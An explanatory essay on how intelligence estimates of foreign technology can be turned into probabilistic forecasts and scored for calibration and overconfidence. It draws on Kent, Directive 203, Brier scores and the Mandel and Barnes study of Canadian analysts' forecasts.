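# Calibration and overconfidence in intelligence and expert forecasts of foreign technology

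## What an estimate of foreign technology claims, and what calibration means

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something its writer does not fully know. Governments ask for estimates of foreign technology because defenses take years to prepare and rivals rarely publish their schedules. In July 1948 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent President Truman its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 (Burr 2009).

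An error of that size could come from bad estimating or bad luck, and nobody can tell which from the error alone. Telling them apart takes a series of estimates, each with a clear claim.

### Capability, intention and date

An estimate of a rival's technology can contain three claims: what the rival can build, whether it intends to, and when it could do so. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) contains all three. It is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The agencies had high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to. They also judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in fall 2003, but they did not know whether it intended to develop weapons at the time of the estimate. They thought Iran would probably be technically capable of producing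 enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, though the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this was unlikely before 2013.

That last claim is about when Iran would have a capability, so the 2010–2015 judgment could have been right even if Iran had gone decades without building a bomb. Two years earlier, in May 2005, the same agencies called it unlikely that Iran would make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s. The dates are similar, but the 2005 date is for a weapon and the later one is for the material to make one, so comparing them shows very little about whether the agencies had changed their minds.

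US intelligence agencies changed their minds about Iran's intentions. In 2005 they had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they had high confidence that the program had stopped in 2003, two years before the earlier estimate, and they conceded that Iran seemed less determined than they had judged. Gregory Treverton reports in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) that the 2007 finding held up and that senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012.

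Intentions are harder to estimate than capabilities. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, pointed out in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a judgment about intentions may concern something "no man alive can know", because the rival may not have decided yet. Treverton distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer somewhere (how many centrifuges does Iran have?), from mysteries, which don't (how would its leaders respond to a new offer?). In 2007, the National Intelligence Council noted that a ten-year horizon suits estimates of capability better than estimates of intention.

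American statements about Chinese artificial intelligence also need sorting into claims about intention and claims about capability. According to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment described China as seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. That describes an intention, so it is a misreading to cite 2030 as the year US intelligence expects China to take the lead. The 2026 assessment, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), ranks China as "the most capable competitor", which is a claim about capability with no date.

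### Who makes the estimates

In the United States, the most formal estimates are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). A senior official, a congressional leader or the National Intelligence Council itself asks the question. One or more analysts write a draft, representatives of the agencies go through it line by line and assign a confidence level to each main judgment, and the agency heads approve the result. The process normally takes at least several months. The final text is negotiated and includes dissents, such as the State Department's, alongside the majority view.

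Governments also ask panels of experts for estimates. In the summer of 1945, the committee advising on postwar nuclear policy questioned American industrialists about Soviet industry. Vince Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports their answers from the minutes. The president of DuPont estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like the one at Hanford that supplied the US bomb project, assuming they already had the basic plans. A Union Carbide vice president said they would need at least ten years to build a uranium separation plant if they lacked American know-how. Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project and heard these estimates, expected the Soviets to take twenty years to build the bomb itself. The industrialists knew their own factories well but knew much less about Soviet ones.

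Forecasting platforms, the newest source, are websites or tournaments where many people post probabilities on the same questions and the organizers score them once the answers are known. A US intelligence research agency ran such a tournament on geopolitical questions for several years, and J. Peter Scoblic notes in *Beacon and Warning* (2018) that the best performers drew the finest distinctions between probabilities. That skill may not carry over from politics to foreign weapons or AI.

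### Likelihood

Likelihood is how probable the event is, stated in words or as a number. Estimates customarily use words, and Kent learned in 1951 how differently people can interpret them. That March, an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65/35 in favor of an attack, which startled the man because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, he drew up a chart that matched five expressions to five ranges of odds, and he reserved the bare word "possible" for events to which nobody could attach odds. Some colleagues laughed. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that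 he was forcing a false precision on language. Scoblic quotes him telling one critic, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." The chart never went into the NIEs as a glossary, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though he kept arguing his case.

The US intelligence community eventually adopted a chart. Since January 2015, Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as *Analytic Standards* (2015), has required analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two fixed sets of seven terms. The table shows both sets beside Kent's nearest equivalents, with his "give or take" margins converted to ranges.

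| Directive 203 terms | Directive 203 | Kent's term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | none | none |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | probably not | 20–40% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | chances about even | 40–60% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | probable | 63–87% |
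| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | none | none |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 87–99% |

Kent's scheme leaves gaps between some of its ranges, and an event with a 15% chance falls into one of them. He also admitted in a footnote that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the estimator meant. The Directive 203 bands leave no gaps, but some are wide enough that an analyst who thinks 56% and one who thinks 79% both write "likely". The two charts also use different terms for some of the same probabilities, which matters to anyone grading old estimates. Kent would have called a 90% chance "almost certain", but an analyst today must call it "very likely".

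Numerical probabilities would settle this, but they have been rare. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found only 16 with any quantitative expression of probability, even counting phrases like "close to even".

### Analytic confidence

Analytic confidence describes how strong the evidence and reasoning behind a stated likelihood are. Under the National Intelligence Council's 2007 definitions, which are typical, high confidence generally means good information or a question that permits a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or questionable information. The Council warned that even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong.

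Likelihood and confidence measure different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a coin, where an analyst should have high confidence that the chance of heads is one in two. The outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but confidence in the estimate is as high as it can be because further study of a fair coin would hardly change it. Suppose an analyst puts a 60% chance on a Chinese laboratory matching the best American model within a year, based on two news reports and a guess about chip supplies. Her confidence in that likelihood is low, and by saying so she tells a minister that her estimate might be 35% or 80% next month.

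In practice, analysts mix up likelihood and confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the 2007 Iran judgments where "confidence" is used in place of a probability, as in "we judge with high confidence" that the halt occurred. The agencies did pair "moderate confidence" with "probably" in the 2010–2015 judgment, although Friedman and Zeckhauser say that none of the 2007 judgments carries both a likelihood and a confidence level. Their larger complaint still holds. If analysts have moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its program, a reader can't tell whether the chance of a restart is 20% or 60%. Directive 203 now bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It doesn't require them to turn every "high confidence" into a probability, and without one there is nothing to check against events.

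### Calibration and its neighbors

Grading estimates by how many came true, the "batting average" that intelligence writers are fond of, rewards analysts for hiding doubt that readers need to know about. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a political forecast. An analyst in spring 2012 thinks there is a 60% chance that Syria's president will last the year. If she declares that he will, she can expect 0.6 points. If she reports her real view and earns whatever probability she gave to the outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52.

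Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an agency says on twenty occasions that a foreign missile has an 80% chance of flying by the end of the year, and sixteen fly, the agency is well calibrated at 80%. The four misses are expected, because an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen about one time in five.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without showing which programs are more likely to succeed. Suppose that half of all such programs succeed on time, so that the base rate, the past frequency of events of this kind, is 50%. A forecaster who gives each of twenty programs a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated if ten succeed, but her forecasts don't distinguish one program from another. A better forecaster gives ten of them an 80% chance, and eight succeed. She gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two succeed. She is just as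 well calibrated, but her forecasts also have discrimination, meaning that she gave higher probabilities to the events that happened more often.

Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than the outcomes justify. If only eleven of those twenty missiles had flown, the agency's 80% forecasts would have come true 55% of the time. Overconfident forecasts of dates give ranges that are too narrow. An analyst might give ten ranges of years, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the first flight of some weapon. If only five contain it, the share that do, which forecasters call the coverage, is 50% when it should be about 80%.

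Underconfidence is the reverse, as when an analyst gives twenty events a 60% chance each and nineteen of them happen. A minister who would have acted on 95% may do nothing at 60%, so underconfidence can do harm even though it looks prudent.

Directional bias, a tendency to place events too early or too late, is a separate fault. If an analyst names, for each of ten programs, the year by which success is as likely as not, about five programs should succeed by those years. If nine do, his estimates are too late, and widening his ranges equally in both directions would leave their centers just as late. Another analyst might give ranges that are far too narrow, with events falling before them as often as after them. He would be badly overconfident but have no directional bias.

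### Why one miss proves little

A well-calibrated forecaster is wrong one time in ten when 90% confident. Over ten unrelated forecasts at 90%, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Suppose an overconfident forecaster's 90% events happen only 70% of the time. That forecaster is three times as likely as a calibrated one to miss on any one of them (30% against 10%), so a single miss is some evidence of overconfidence. A reader who first thought the forecaster equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident should now put the odds of overconfidence at three to one. A reader who had good grounds for nine to one odds that the forecaster was calibrated should still put them at three to one. Twenty such forecasts are much better evidence, because a calibrated forecaster has about a 4% chance of five or more misses and the overconfident one about 76%.

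Calibration arithmetic assumes that forecasts are independent, but estimates of one program seldom are. Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found the mid-1953 date for the first Soviet bomb still in a CIA report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Each reissue repeated the same error, so the whole series counts as roughly one miss.

A miss is also stronger evidence of overconfidence when the forecaster was more certain. If someone calls an event impossible and it then happens, that one case is enough to show overconfidence. The 1948 memorandum comes fairly close to this, since the test came ten months before the earliest date its drafters thought remotely possible. On the Directive 203 scale, "remote" means at most 5%, so events that a calibrated forecaster calls remote should happen no more than one time in twenty. But the drafters gave no number,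 and the scale came 67 years later, so applying the 5% figure to their forecast is a guess at what they meant.

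## How to turn an estimate into a forecast and score it

Most published estimates cannot be scored as written because they mix forecasts with explanations, leave out deadlines and use words where a scorer needs numbers. Someone has to fix these problems before scoring, and different fixes can give different scores.

Much of this section draws on Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which scored forecasts in reports that 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Most of the forecasts were political, so the method can be applied to foreign technology with more confidence than the results can.

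### Picking out the forecasts

One report can contain several kinds of judgment. In the March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) forecast that hardship in Cuba and Haiti "almost certainly will continue in 2026" and made a conditional forecast that migration surges might follow if conditions worsen. It also made a judgment about the present, that drugs from Mexico "probably" still enter mainly through official border crossings, and offered an explanation, that counterterrorism operations "probably" drove terrorist groups to recruit online.

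Among forecasts, only unconditional ones can be scored directly. Judgments about the present or past can also be scored directly if the truth later comes out, and they need no deadline. The 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its weapons program is an example. Scorers usually drop conditional forecasts because the condition is often never met.

Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, 2,315 (60%) were unconditional forecasts, 15% were conditional forecasts and 25% were explanations. Analysts classified the judgments, and their managers made the final decisions. Reports often state a judgment in the summary and repeat it in the body, and Mandel and Barnes counted only the first appearance.

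Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 events from 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. They followed a written protocol that kept the original wording and split compound sentences. In one sentence of the 2007 estimate on Iraq, for example, the agencies judged that outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of violence or of the prospects for stability. Raters later judged the claim about violence wrong and the claim about stability right. A written protocol also keeps scorers from extracting only the famous misses they remember.

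### Fixing the event, the deadline and the judge

In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) imagine an analyst who writes that Syria's president will likely lose power "soon". If he goes into exile two years later, reasonable people can disagree about whether the analyst was right. A deadline such as "by 31 December 2015" would prevent that disagreement.

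If a forecast has no deadline, the scorer has to set one, preferably by the same rule for every forecast in the set. Mandel and Barnes based it on the period the report covered. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), a study of old US estimates of other countries' nuclear intentions, uses the ten-year window that the drafters were told to cover. For the 2026 threat assessment, one year is the natural default because its stated focus is mainly the next year.

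The event must be defined just as carefully. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, turned passages from 41 US intelligence reports into questions for a prediction market, a website where officials traded points on the answers. Their invented example, modeled on the real reports, starts with a warning that the danger of violence spreading inside "Country X" will grow over the coming year. The question became whether two named groups would have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. The resolution rules specified who counted as a member of each group and which news organizations would decide the outcome. Government reviewers outside the market then checked each question against its passage.

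The precise forecast loses part of what the estimate meant. If Country X had fallen into violence between two other groups, the analysts would have been right but the forecast would have been wrong. Lehner and colleagues heard a similar complaint from people who had written forecasts, who said that a precise question loses some of the meaning of a phrase like "backing down".

The same repair works on a sentence about AI. The US agencies concluded in March 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Like the 2025 wording, this states an aim and gives no odds of success. A scorable forecast about success might read:

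> There is a 25% chance that the best AI model publicly available on 31 December 2030 from a developer based in China will score at least as high as the best one from a developer based in the United States. The score is the average on new tests that [named government laboratory] writes and runs in January 2031. If the laboratory publishes no result by 30 June 2031, the forecast is void.

The 25% is only an example. The tests have to be new because strong models may tie at the top score on any test written years earlier, and every tie would count as a yes. The rewrite doesn't cover models that a laboratory keeps to itself, military use, or which country's models the rest of the world adopts. A minister who cares about those things needs separate forecasts for them.

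### Turning words into numbers

Canadian analysts used a fixed codebook to put numbers beside the words in the internal version of each report. They chose from nine permitted values between 0/10 and 10/10, writing forecasts such as "very unlikely [1/10]" and "almost certain [9/10]". The finished reports did not include the numbers. Mandel recalls in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers also reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

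Lehner and colleagues had no such numbers, so they asked several experienced readers to estimate the probability that each document implied, regardless of their own beliefs, and averaged the answers. Three readers inferred 90%, 90% and 85% for a forecast that Arab groups in Kirkuk would violently resist Kurdish encroachment, but 70%, 30% and 50% for one about Turkey closing a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq. Over the 201 events that all three readers rated, the correlation between them was 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement, but one reader's numbers averaged 71% and another's 62%. The reports that Stastny and Lehner used were harder to interpret, and the inferred numbers differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers.

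A codebook that the author uses while writing records what she meant, whereas inferred probabilities record how readers understood the text, which is arguably what matters to a minister. They can also be collected for any document, including one whose author has died or disagrees with the scorer. Their main weakness comes from averaging the readers' answers. The average for Turkey is 50%, which looks like a forecast of even odds, but it reflects disagreement among readers. Averaging also pulls numbers toward the middle, which can hide overconfidence.

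Readers who know how things turned out might also adjust their numbers to fit. Lehner and colleagues tested this by having readers rate three Stratfor documents before the events and four similar ones afterwards. The forecasts rated beforehand looked more accurate, the opposite of what hindsight would produce, but the few documents covered different years. Readers' own opinions do slightly affect the numbers they infer. In Stastny and Lehner's data, a reader's inferred number fell on the same side of the average as her personal view 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

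A codebook has neither method's advantage when a scorer applies it afterwards to forecasts by people who never used it. Friedman and Zeckhauser assign 65% to "likely" by spacing the seven standard terms evenly, and they cite a review of 20 studies in which people put it at 69% on average. The midpoint of the Directive 203 range is 67.5%, and the midpoint of Kent's range for "probable" is 75%. If 70% of the events an agency calls "likely" happen, the agency looks underconfident when the word is scored as 65% and overconfident when it is scored as 75%. A five-point gap in a set of verbal forecasts is therefore not evidence of either. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest checking whether "very likely" events happen more often than "likely" ones, without converting the words to numbers. This is often the strongest test possible with old documents.

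The Canadian practice is better for new estimates. The author records a numerical probability when writing the estimate, even if the minister receives only the words.

### "Could" and "might"

The codebook had no number for "could" or "might". No outcome can disprove statements such as the 2026 threat assessment's warning that changes to immigration law "could trigger unexpected spikes" in migration.

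Such words left 372 of the Canadian forecasts (16%) without a number. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, so 44% dropped out. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* reports that 54 of 253 judgments (21%) in the old nuclear estimates were too vague to test.

A scorer can leave vague forecasts out of the main score but should report how many there were and check whether including them would change the result. Mandel and Barnes checked by giving each one 50%, which raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097 (lower is better). The 50% is a convention, and it overstates the claim when analysts write "could" about dangers they think improbable, as they often do. Still, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, which seems fair for a sentence that gave the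 reader no odds. Miller worried that the later estimates looked more accurate only because their drafters had used more vague words, but the vague share fell from 25% in 1957 to 15% in 1966.

Readers can sometimes infer from context what probability an old report meant by "could". If their estimates vary widely, Stastny and Lehner would take that as evidence that the report made no meaningful forecast. An author who is still writing can avoid this ambiguity by giving a number, such as "a 10% chance", or cutting the sentence.

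### Recording what happened

The analyst who made a forecast shouldn't grade it. For the Canadian reports, two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged. About 80% of the forecasts had a clear outcome. The experts marked the rest as partly right, partly wrong or unknown, and the main score omits them. When Mandel and Barnes included them, coding their outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

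Lehner and colleagues went further and hid the forecasts from their raters. Each rater saw only a statement in the past tense and didn't know whether the event had been forecast to happen. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, which implies that each was right about 88% of the time.

Grading errors can make a well-calibrated agency look overconfident. If 75% of a group of events happened and raters are right 90% of the time, they will report that 70% happened (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Lehner and colleagues used the raters' error rate to correct for this. Readers had put 51 events at about 90%. Raters judged that 41 of them (80%) had happened, and the corrected figure was 84%.

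The Canadian study's public data file, also titled *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), is an example of a usable record. For each forecast, it lists the probability, the outcome, the Brier score, the analyst's experience, the time window, and ratings of the forecast's difficulty and importance.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

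B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Unlike the batting average, the Brier score gives analysts no reason to exaggerate. The analyst who believed that Syria's president had a 60% chance of lasting the year would expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she reported 60%, and a worse 0.40 if she said he was certain to last.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe another rule with this property, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecaster who gave 40% to an event that happened scores ln(0.40), or −0.92. This rule is much harsher on false certainty than the Brier score. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score on one forecast is 1.

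One Brier score mixes up the difficulty of the questions with the skill of the forecaster, so scorers usually split it. They group the forecasts by stated probability. Let N_k be the number of forecasts in group k, f_k their stated probability, o_k the share of them that came true, and ō the share of all the forecasts that came true. Then

B = VI − DI + CI

VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) Σ N_k (o_k − ō)²

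CI = (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − o_k)²

VI, the base-rate variance, is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall base rate. DI measures discrimination, which improves the score by lowering it, and CI measures miscalibration, which raises it.

Suppose an analyst makes twenty forecasts about foreign weapons programs. She gives ten of them a 90% probability, and seven come true. She gives the other ten a 30% probability, and three come true.

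| Stated probability | Came true | Discrimination: (o_k − ō)² | Miscalibration: (f_k − o_k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 of 10 | (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | 3 of 10 | (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0 |
| All | 10 of 20 | DI = 0.04 | CI = 0.02 |

Half of the events happened, so VI is 0.25, and her score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.23. If she had said 70% instead of 90%, her forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated and her score would have been 0.21. Dividing DI by VI gives the share of the variation in outcomes that her forecasts explain, here 16%.

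CI squares its errors, so it can't tell overconfidence from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes use a signed confidence index for that:

CCI = (1/N) [ Σ N_k (f_k − o_k) for groups above 50% + Σ N_k (o_k − f_k) for groups below 50% ]

A positive index means overconfidence and a negative index means underconfidence. The analyst's index is (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0)/20 = +0.10. Because the index is an average, a forecaster who is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 70% can have an index near zero, so it is best reported with CI.

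Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the best possible forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses, but about 0.07 by always giving a 1 in 13 chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The choice of what to publish also affects scores, as Lehner and colleagues noticed when the 14 documents they studied scored poorly on error and discrimination but well on calibration. Authors rarely write about the obvious and prefer to write about what will happen rather than what won't, so 61% of the scored forecasts lay between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated author who publishes only 75% forecasts will score 0.19 with zero discrimination, however good her unpublished judgments are. Calibration is therefore the more trustworthy measure for a set of published estimates. The Brier score works best when several forecasters answer the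 same questions.

### How much a short record proves

The analyst in the example missed three of her ten 90% calls. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss three or more of ten such calls 7% of the time. Her record suggests overconfidence, but an agency with a dozen divisions should expect about one of them to do this badly by luck alone.

The calibration index (CI) has the same weakness, though it is easier to overlook. Chance raises CI above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because eight or ten hits out of ten are common when the true rate is 90%. Such a forecaster who makes ten calls at 90% and ten at 30% can expect a CI of 0.015, only slightly better than the analyst's 0.02. With 1,514 forecasts, the number in the main Canadian analysis, chance adds less than 0.001.

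Linked forecasts provide even less evidence of calibration, as with the CIA's reissued date for the Soviet bomb. Ten forecasts about ten Chinese laboratories may all depend on whether China can get enough advanced chips. If all ten come true or fail together, a calibrated forecaster who gives each one 90% will miss all ten one time in ten, and the ten count as one forecast. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of forecasts as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between outcomes. At a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasts carry as much information as about 3.6 independent ones, and at 0.5, about 1.8. Nobody knows r accurately for a real set of estimates, but a scorer can at least group the forecasts that share an assumption and report the number of groups beside the number of forecasts.

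### Scoring dates

Estimates of foreign technology often give a year instead of a probability. The simplest way to score such a forecast is the signed timing error, the actual date minus the forecast date, which is positive when the forecast was too early. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith's 1969 article for fellow CIA officers, lists NIE forecasts of Soviet weapons with the dates the weapons arrived. The table uses four of these forecasts, with the midpoint where the drafters gave a range.

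| NIE of | Forecast | Arrived | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | jet medium bombers in 1952 | 1954 | +2 |
| 1954 | intercontinental missile ready for series production about 1963 | operational in 1960 | −3 |
| 1959 | first missile defense in 1963–1966 | 1968 | +3.5 |
| 1965 | new submarine missile in 1967–1968 | 1968 | +0.5 |

The average error, which measures directional bias, is +0.75 years, and the average error ignoring sign, which measures accuracy, is 2.25 years. Four cases are far too few to estimate either reliably.

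In a fifth case, the error depends on how the event is defined. In October 1953 the agencies wrote that the Soviets could develop a surface-to-air missile of native design by 1955. A missile based on a German design was already in service around Moscow in 1953, and the next type followed in 1958 or early 1959. The forecast was two years too late if the first missile counts, or at least three years too early if only the second does. Adding this case to the table changes the average error to +0.2 years under the first definition, or to at least +1.2 years under the second.

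The scorer checks ranges by counting how many contain the event. She needs to know what share of events the ranges were meant to contain, which is missing from old estimates. If a calibrated forecaster gives ten 80% ranges, five or fewer will contain the event about 3% of the time. The scorer should also count separately the events that fell before and after their ranges, since a lopsided count points to directional bias.

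Coverage alone is not enough to judge a forecaster, because one who always gives a range of a century will never miss. Statisticians therefore use an interval score, which adds the width of the range in years to a penalty for missing it, so a lower score is better. For an 80% range, the penalty is 10 points for each year the event falls outside the range. If the 1963–1966 forecast for missile defense was an 80% range, which is a guess, its two-year miss gives it a score of 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. A range of 1960–1970 would have scored 10.

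Some forecast events won't have happened by the time of scoring. In 1965 the agencies thought the Soviets could probably field missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970–1975, and nobody could grade that when Smith wrote in 1969. Scoring only the events that have occurred leaves out the slow ones and makes forecasters look too pessimistic about speed. Suppose analysts in 1965 forecast two weapons for 1975, and one arrives in 1970 and the other in 1985. A scorer in 1976 who drops the missing weapon finds one error of −5 years and concludes that the analysts expect weapons too late. A scorer who keeps it also records an error of at least +1 year for the second weapon, and can already count it as a miss for any range that ended in 1975.

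The cleanest way around this is to have the forecaster give probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance that a rival matches a given model by the end of 2027, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2033. Each is a yes-or-no forecast with its own deadline, although the three are linked. The scorer grades every forecast whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event has happened. Long-range forecasts can still take decades to score. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues used questions that experts had answered in 1988 and 1997 and that became fully resolvable only in 2022.

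### Whether intelligence can be scored at all

Smith drew up his list of weapons to answer a senator who had accused the agencies of underestimating the Soviets. He did not think anyone could score estimates as a whole. He had once expected to compute a batting average for the NIEs, he wrote, but "I tried it, and it proved to be impossible."

One of his reasons was the number of judgments, which he estimated at 25,000 or more in the NIEs since 1950. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people, each checking one judgment a day, would have kept up. They would have had to work weekends to do so. Working only weekdays, it would have taken five or six people, which is still a small team. Checking a random sample would also have been enough.

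Smith's better argument was that most of the judgments were too easy. He guessed that 95% might prove right and compared this to a major-league team playing amateurs in a sandlot. Splitting the Brier score partly addresses this objection. If 95% of the events happen, VI is only 0.0475. An analyst who says 95% every time also scores 0.0475, but the split shows that she has no discrimination and so no skill. The difficulty ratings in the Canadian record still matter, because an analyst can easily get high discrimination by mixing near-certain events with near-impossible ones.

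Many judgments also can't be checked. Nobody may ever learn whether a foreign leader was really in trouble, and a forecast of how a rival would respond to an American move can't be scored if America never makes the move. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge this but point out that hospitals record survival rates even though they can't measure everything about patient care. That is a good reason to score what can be scored. But judgments about leaders' intentions go unscored more often than judgments about events, so a good score on missile tests is weak evidence of how well an agency judges Beijing's intentions.

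Other critics object to probabilities as such. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the scholar Stephen Marrin, who argues that if the CIA had said Iraq "probably" had weapons of mass destruction, there would be no way to tell whether it was accurate. He is nearly right about that single statement, but many "probably" statements can be scored together. The scholar Kristan Wheaton objects that intelligence questions are one of a kind, so their frequencies mean little. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that the score measures the analysts, not the odds of any one event, and that analysts' judgment matters because the questions don't repeat.

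The objection to scoring that applies most strongly to foreign technology is that estimates change policy. Smith imagined an event with a real 60% chance that fails to happen because the United States read the estimate and acted. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suggest measuring this effect by sorting forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that might have, and those that clearly did not, then comparing the groups. They saw no sign of the effect in ten documents, but with 144 scored events and no such sorting, they were unlikely to detect one. An estimate of a rival's AI timeline may well lead to export controls that slow the rival down. The forecaster can allow for this by making the forecast conditional on current controls staying in place, though the forecast is then void if they change.

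Smith's last argument was that an estimate conveys more than its separate sentences. In September 1962 the agencies discussed at length whether the Soviets would put offensive missiles in Cuba. They never wrote that it was improbable, yet every reader took that to be their view. Smith thought they had wanted to say that it was unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for, and he supposed that a scorer would still have marked this wrong. The Brier score measures how wrong a forecast was. A 20% forecast would have received a penalty of 0.64 and a 3% forecast 0.94, and a minister told 20% might have prepared. The method of inferred probabilities also works when an estimate never states its judgment outright, because readers infer their number from the whole document.

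Analysts told Lehner and colleagues that reviewing each case critically is better than keeping score. Reviewers can find what went wrong in one estimate, but they may misremember what was forecast. Tetlock found that political experts later misremembered their own probabilities by 10 to 15 points in the direction of what had happened. Smith observed that the officials who read the estimates judge the whole output by the two or three that mattered to them. With a score, analysts and officials can see how often "almost certainly" has come true, though a score can't fix a bad estimate. Mandel and Irwin reported in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organizations did not keep score.

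## How intelligence analysts and security officials have scored

A handful of studies have measured how well analysts and officials judge uncertainty, and their results differ. Canadian analysts were too cautious. US intelligence reports led readers to expect more than twice as many events as took place. Officials who answered a quick survey were far too confident. Hardly any of the forecasts in these studies concern foreign technology. The publicly known topics are mostly wars, alliances, elections and defense spending.

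### Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 Canadian forecasts, and 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, while a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.24. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts.

Few of the analysts' forecasts lay between 40% and 60%, so they did not earn this score by hedging. They were still underconfident, with probabilities that were on average about eight points closer to 50% than the outcomes justified. The correction that best fitted the record raised forecasts of 75% to about 90% and lowered forecasts of 25% to about 10%. The analysts' average probability was within one point of the share of events that happened, so they had no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate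 how often events would happen.

Underconfidence was greater on harder and more important questions. The median signed confidence index was −0.106 for harder forecasts and −0.044 for easier ones, and −0.071 for more important forecasts and −0.044 for less important ones. The result for difficulty is unusual, because people tend to become more overconfident as questions get harder (the hard–easy effect). Mandel and Barnes attribute the analysts' caution to accountability, since analysts have to defend each forecast to managers and skeptical officials and know the consequences of a mistake on an important question. That is plausible, but they could not test it, because all 15 analysts worked under much the same pressure. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

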